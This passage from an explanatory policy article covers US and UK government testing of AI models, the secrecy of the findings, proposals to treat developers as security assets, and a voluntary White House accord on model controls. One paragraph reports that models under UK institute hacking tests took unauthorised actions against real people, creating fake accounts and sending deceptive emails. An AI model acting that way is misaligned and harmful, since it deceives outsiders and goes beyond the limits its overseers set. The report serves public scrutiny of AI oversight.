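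Secrecy can also hinder safety work. The published reports on the July attack let other developers start fixing similar weaknesses. Protect Democracy argues that developers and outside evaluators cannot tell whether the federal review checks for the same failure or conflicts with those fixes.

### Government testers in Washington and London

The US already had a civilian body that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for publishing its findings, but the center published some assessments. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly ordered it to stop.

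In April the government hired a director for the center and dismissed him within days, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). His replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has taken the job permanently. The center, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

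Former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the US AI testing agency had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Moving closer to the President might bring the testers more money and attention, but it could also tempt them to soften findings that embarrass the administration or the companies it works with. Without published reports, outsiders could not tell whether this had happened.

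The UK's AI Security Institute still publishes some of its results. In the summer it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off their main cyber safeguards. Because the institute disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own controls along with its findings about the models, readers can reasonably give its other reports more weight.

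But the British institute also depends on the companies' cooperation. In 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit one of its models to the institute, which also could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a developer changes its safeguards after they are tested, the results are weak evidence about the version the public uses. Like METR, the institute can publish its doubts, but it cannot make a company wait for it to finish testing.

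### Treating developers as national security assets

Some people think the government should go further and protect AI developers as it protects weapons laboratories. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, arguing that the most advanced AI would soon determine which countries held military power and that no start-up could keep its models safe from Chinese spies. He expected the government to take charge of the work within a few years and move the core researchers into secure facilities.

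Spying is a real threat, and the government has begun to respond without taking control of the industry. The President's June memorandum on national security also tells defence and intelligence officials to work with the industry on protecting data centres and AI technology. They can share information about threats, test systems with companies and give technical help.

Security clearances could do some things that contracts cannot. Government vetting might catch a spy whom a company would hire, and the threat of prison would deter leaks to a foreign state better than the threat of a lawsuit. Officials could tell cleared engineers about specific threats and show them the NSA's benchmark, so a developer could at least check whether the test was sensible. If the law also treated developers as intelligence contractors, an engineer with a serious concern could take it to an inspector general and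 then to the intelligence committees in Congress.

State secrecy rules would also remove much of the scrutiny developers now face. Jacob Coxon could resign from Anthropic and criticise it the same day, but a researcher with access to the most sensitive intelligence must usually submit writings on related subjects for official review, even after leaving. METR would need the government's permission as well as Anthropic's to publish its findings. If someone sued a developer over a dangerous model, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which might end the case. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so a company that required clearances would lose many of its foreign researchers or have to keep them away from its best models.

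Giving a company's staff security clearances would not by itself make the company's own research classified. Congress could change this, as it did for nuclear weapons. The government treats information about their design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, including a private citizen. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had used unclassified sources. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. A similar rule for AI would cover work that thousands of researchers around the world do openly, and a safety researcher could break the law by publishing a discovery about how models deceive their users.

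Lori Trahan, who introduced a rival plan, the FRONTIER Act, with Jay Obernolte, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill would still need a confidential channel for dangerous details, but the law setting out the Commerce Department's powers would be public.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Unlike the framework, this one-page agreement is public, but it contains few details. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons and prevent the models from breaking into other systems. Each company would also have an internal team to check that the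 controls work, an external auditor and oversight by its board.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "self-policing". His signature could not make it binding, and it did not need approval from Congress. Someone hurt by a model could not sue a company just for failing to appoint an auditor. The White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but it has not announced any.

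CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will stop models from getting into systems unexpectedly. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

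These dates make the promises easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January to name its auditor. None of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The companies also choose their own auditors and write their own standards, so two of them could meet every deadline with very different safeguards.
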